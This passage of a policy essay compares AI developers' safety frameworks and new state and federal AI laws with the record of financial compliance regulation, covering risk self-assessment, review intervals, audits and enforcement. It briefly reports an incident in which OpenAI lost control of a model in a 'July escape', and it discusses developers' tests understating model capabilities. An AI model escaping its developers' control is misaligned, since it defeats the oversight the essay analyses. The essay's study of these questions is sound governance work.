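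The prediction is plausible but weakly supported. It would be wrong if developers kept or added numerical thresholds and deadlines in their 2027 and 2028 reviews. The length of the frameworks would be a poor test, because New York will require more detail from 2027 and a developer can add pages without adding a promise anyone could check.

### Most failures will be in execution

Companies that are growing fast, or trying to, will more often neglect a sound policy than lack one. TD Bank kept its anti-money-laundering budget flat while profits rose, HSBC froze compliance staffing to improve returns, and managers at more than 100 firms ignored their firms' bans on texting. AI developers face similar pressure when a safety test delays the release of a finished model.

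AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on measures such as watermarks, which show that AI produced an image or text, and worst on securing model weights. Customers can see some of the benefit of a watermark, but they cannot easily tell how well a company guards its weights.

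This prediction has moderate support. Investigators find it easier to prove that a firm broke its own policy than that the policy was poor, so execution failures may be overrepresented in the case files. Knight Capital's loss, by contrast, came mainly from gaps in its written program. From 2028, Illinois auditors will have to report material departures from developers' frameworks. If they find few, but serious incidents keep arising from dangers the frameworks never addressed, the frameworks' design is the bigger problem.

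### Developers will underestimate risks they measure themselves

The best-supported prediction is that AI developers will understate a model's risk when it nears a danger threshold. In three studies using different data, banks reported lower risk when a higher figure would have cost them more, and AI developers near a threshold face the same incentive.

A developer's tests can miss a model's abilities even if nobody falsifies a result. Testers checking whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, can stop after ten attempts or after a thousand, and they can give the model better or worse tools. Each choice may be defensible, but if the developer usually picks the cheaper option, its tests will tend to miss things the model can do.

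Outsiders could check the prediction by repeating developers' tests on the same models. The prediction would be wrong if developers' original results were too high as often as too low, including for models close to a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements. In 2026, Anthropic raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk and later declared that it had met a threshold, which is some evidence against the prediction. METR's complaint that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research supports the prediction.

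### Enforcement will follow visible harm and use general law

State attorneys general will mostly act after an incident becomes public and rely on laws against deception and unfair business practices. The SEC's case against Knight followed a very public loss. The SEC has also penalized weak policies without alleging an illegal trade, but it relied on a statute and examiners that California lacks for AI frameworks.

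California's suit against OpenAI fits the prediction, but it is only one case. The prediction is fairly strong for the states and weaker for the European Union, where the Commission can object to a framework before anything goes wrong. The prediction would be wrong if a state penalized a developer under one of the new laws by the end of 2028 for a poor framework or a broken promise that had harmed no one.

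### Outside examination will matter more than better text

Client complaints against advisers rose after they moved from SEC to state oversight, and federal examiners rated banks more harshly than state examiners did. A firm's conduct seems to depend partly on who examines it and how strictly. The evidence is only moderate, because the advisers who moved also stopped being subject to the SEC's compliance rule. Brokers improved after a rule made their managers vouch for specific controls, so the wording of a duty can matter too. Examination can also fail, as it did with Bernard Madoff.

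The state laws offer a rough test. New York's requirement for detailed frameworks takes effect in January 2027, a year before Illinois's audits begin. If developers' safety testing clearly improved during 2027 and the audits then added little, the framework requirement would have mattered more than the financial record suggests. The comparison will be imperfect because six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

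### How far AI can move between annual reviews

California requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, as the SEC requires of investment advisers. A year is a reasonable interval for an adviser, whose products and conflicts of interest usually change slowly, but it may be far too long for a developer whose next model can have new capabilities.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. On eight AI research tasks, each model proposed experiments, and the same separate coding agent carried them all out. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5. By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

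A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows over *T* months by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If models' efficiency at this kind of research doubles every three months and a framework is reviewed every twelve, a framework that fitted the developer's models at one review would apply to models 16 times as efficient (2^4) just before the next. The doubling time is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, ignoring the computing time it used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

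| Time between reviews | Efficiency, doubling every 3 months | Range for 5.0 to 1.7 months | Final score, doubling every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 times | 5.3 to 133 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.3 to 11.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 times | 1.2 times |

A sixteenfold rise in efficiency does not make a model sixteen times as dangerous. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much real research, and the faster trend is only about a year old. But AI research ability affects how soon models gain every other ability. An annual review is much too slow if the faster measure is the better guide, and tolerable if the final score is.

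SB 53 also requires release reports and quarterly summaries. These will help, but a developer can produce them by applying its existing thresholds. It has to consider whether those thresholds still make sense only when it reviews its framework.

A review could instead follow an event, as the SEC suggested to advisers in 2003 and FinCEN's 2026 proposal would require of banks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the schedule to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change daily, such as how a model responds to customers. An auditor's approval would lapse when the facts it depended on changed.

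Unlike scheduled reviews, event-based reviews become more frequent when progress speeds up. If a developer had to review its framework whenever a chosen measure doubled, it would do so four times a year at the faster rate and less than once a year at the slower one. But this only works if someone recognizes the event, and Knight did not treat an earlier, smaller failure as a reason to review its other systems. A developer that runs its own capability tests could also delay a review by running weak tests.

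Qualifying events are also hard to define. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change to a model should trigger a new assessment, and developers may update a model almost weekly. A sensible rule would combine a maximum interval between assessments, perhaps six months, with a short list of triggers that includes internal use of a much stronger model. A trigger tied only to public releases would come too late if a company's staff had already been using the model for months.

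### Where the comparison with finance could fail

Financial regulators see many small violations and can learn from them which controls fail. The AI laws are mainly about disasters that may never happen, so a weak framework could go unnoticed for years and then fail once, with terrible results. AI safety frameworks may therefore work less well than the financial record suggests. Near misses could provide some of the missing experience. If developers sent a regulator full reports whenever they lost control of a model in testing, the regulator could study them much as bank examiners study small lapses.

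Industries with rare but severe accidents may be better models than finance in some respects. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes covering sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable lead institution, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or enforcement. SB 53 is weak on clear requirements and checks on compliance. However, Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime had produced the best results, because so little security data was public.

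*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws instead on the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis to protect the whole banking system. It argues that these tools suit the buildup of similar risks inside several AI developers better than current AI governance does. A developer could create a kind of buffer by applying its safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If the relevant capability doubled every three months, the buffer would have to cover a sixteenfold increase to last between annual reviews.

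AI has few large developers, so a regulator could keep a permanent team at each one, which eases one problem in the financial record. But the regulator may hesitate to restrict a developer that hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on when there are few alternatives, much as the Federal Reserve relaxed its limit on Wells Fargo's growth during the pandemic.

Experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities and which safeguards work. Poor design may therefore cause a larger share of failures in AI than in finance, where the law is more settled. That possibility weakens the prediction about execution. The disagreement also increases the risk that hindsight will distort judgments of a framework after an accident.

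Outsiders can check AI developers' safety frameworks more easily than banks' compliance programs, because the frameworks are published and the programs are confidential. Stelling and colleagues expect investors and business customers, as well as regulators, to use public assessments of the frameworks, and the accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex came from a watchdog group. Readers still have to notice when a commitment changes. Zhu found that developers' own explanations did not clearly identify 64 percent of substantive changes and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. Developers failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them.

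### Four proposals, judged by the record

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what changed. As an easy fix, Zhu suggests requiring the developer to list each altered commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the framework would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3 of its policy, the largest revision. The requirement would make weakened commitments easier to see, but it would not prevent developers from weakening them.

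Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes two checks. "Compliance assurance" establishes whether a developer follows its framework, and "adequacy assurance" establishes whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Financial regulators likewise judge a compliance program's implementation separately from its design. Under ARI's plan, private verifiers could eventually help with compliance checks, but the government would always decide whether a framework is adequate.

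The financial record supports this division. A private tester can check whether a company followed its own written rules, but deciding how much danger the public should accept is a political judgment. ARI also wants a standing team of examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. To keep examiners from deferring to the company, a problem that an internal review found at the New York Fed, ARI would rotate them and restrict moves between the government and the companies.

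ARI's plan also addresses slow repairs like those at Silicon Valley Bank. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they settled it. Delay would cost the developer money, as the growth limit cost Wells Fargo. ARI would also require confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated a developer's research, and a report within four business days of any material change. The government could not penalize a developer just for making a truthful disclosure, so developers would have less to fear from reporting their own problems.

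The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force a review, but the plan could also lapse. The federal security program for chemical plants, one of the seven that Mitch and colleagues studied, lost its legal authority in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn some of these ideas into law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them at least yearly. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and to report at least every six months.

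Several details of the bill address failures from the financial record:

- The verifier must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer has less opportunity to soften it first, as a bank did with PricewaterhouseCoopers's report in New York.
- Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its July escape within 72 hours of learning enough about it.
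- The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies again each day the violation continues. A developer that took 90 days to fix one violation could owe $90 million, whereas SB 53 sets a limit of $1 million per violation and says nothing about each further day.

The bill's standard for adequacy is less convincing. A model passes if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A developer could therefore justify an enormous risk by forecasting enormous benefits, such as cures for major diseases. The developer would supply much of the evidence on both sides, and the bank studies suggest that its estimates would lean in its favor. Unlike ARI, the bill also leaves the regular assessment of adequacy to a private verifier that the developer selects, though the government licenses the verifier and can revoke its license.

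According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It mainly targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. ARI would instead let developers satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal duty that is at least as strict, and would let states require more.

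On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for stricter AI safety requirements, the result of a review that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

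State-set standards would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because a developer could no longer comply by faithfully following a poor framework. Testing during training would also cover models before anyone outside the company uses them. But the recommended baseline standards would cover all AI companies, so they are open to the SEC's old objection to uniform requirements for very different firms. A standard suited to the largest developers could be pointless for a company that makes scheduling software.

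Most of these plans need auditors who can uncover information that a company has not volunteered. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet has the technical means for audits at the top two levels. An audit at the lowest level might therefore miss a determined fraud, as the SEC's examinations of Madoff did. A law that requires an "independent audit" without specifying how deep it must go could give the public more confidence than the audit justifies.

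### The case against fixed standards and outside auditors

Fixed standards may become outdated, as early computing thresholds that would have missed o1-mini show. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), policy researcher Dean Ball argues that government agencies are unlikely to adapt quickly enough. Ball would let developers choose among competing private overseers, which the government would authorize and supervise. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

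The objection is strong against a standard that names a particular test or score, but weaker against one that specifies what a control must achieve. The SEC's market access rule lets each broker choose its own order limits, so the rule did not become obsolete when trading became faster. An AI standard could similarly require a developer to set a measurable threshold, let outsiders repeat the test, and stop a release if the model fails. The developer would still choose the test, and examiners could reject a weak one, as US regulators rejected banks' early living wills.

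Ball's alternative would let developers choose their overseer, so a lenient one would attract clients. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. But the proposal would also protect developers from lawsuits, so a developer would lose less if its overseer had been too lenient. ARI, by contrast, would give developers no immunity for passing an examination.

Officials may also lack the expertise to apply any standard well, as the SEC's examiners did with Madoff. AI companies can pay far more than a government agency for people who know how to test frontier models. ARI proposes special hiring and pay rules, like those of a national laboratory. This is affordable because there are few developers, but recruitment would take time. A legislature that passed standards before funding examiners would again have to rely on the companies' own assurances.

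Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise, but they may become dependent on the companies they check. Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also want alternatives to letting companies choose and pay their auditors. ARI would route fees through a fund run by the regulator. If there were enough verifiers, it would also have two examine each area of risk, with the government assigning one of them.

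Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent, and there may not be seven developers large enough. If there aren't, the auditor would have to find other work, accept a higher limit, or get its fees from someone other than the companies it audits.
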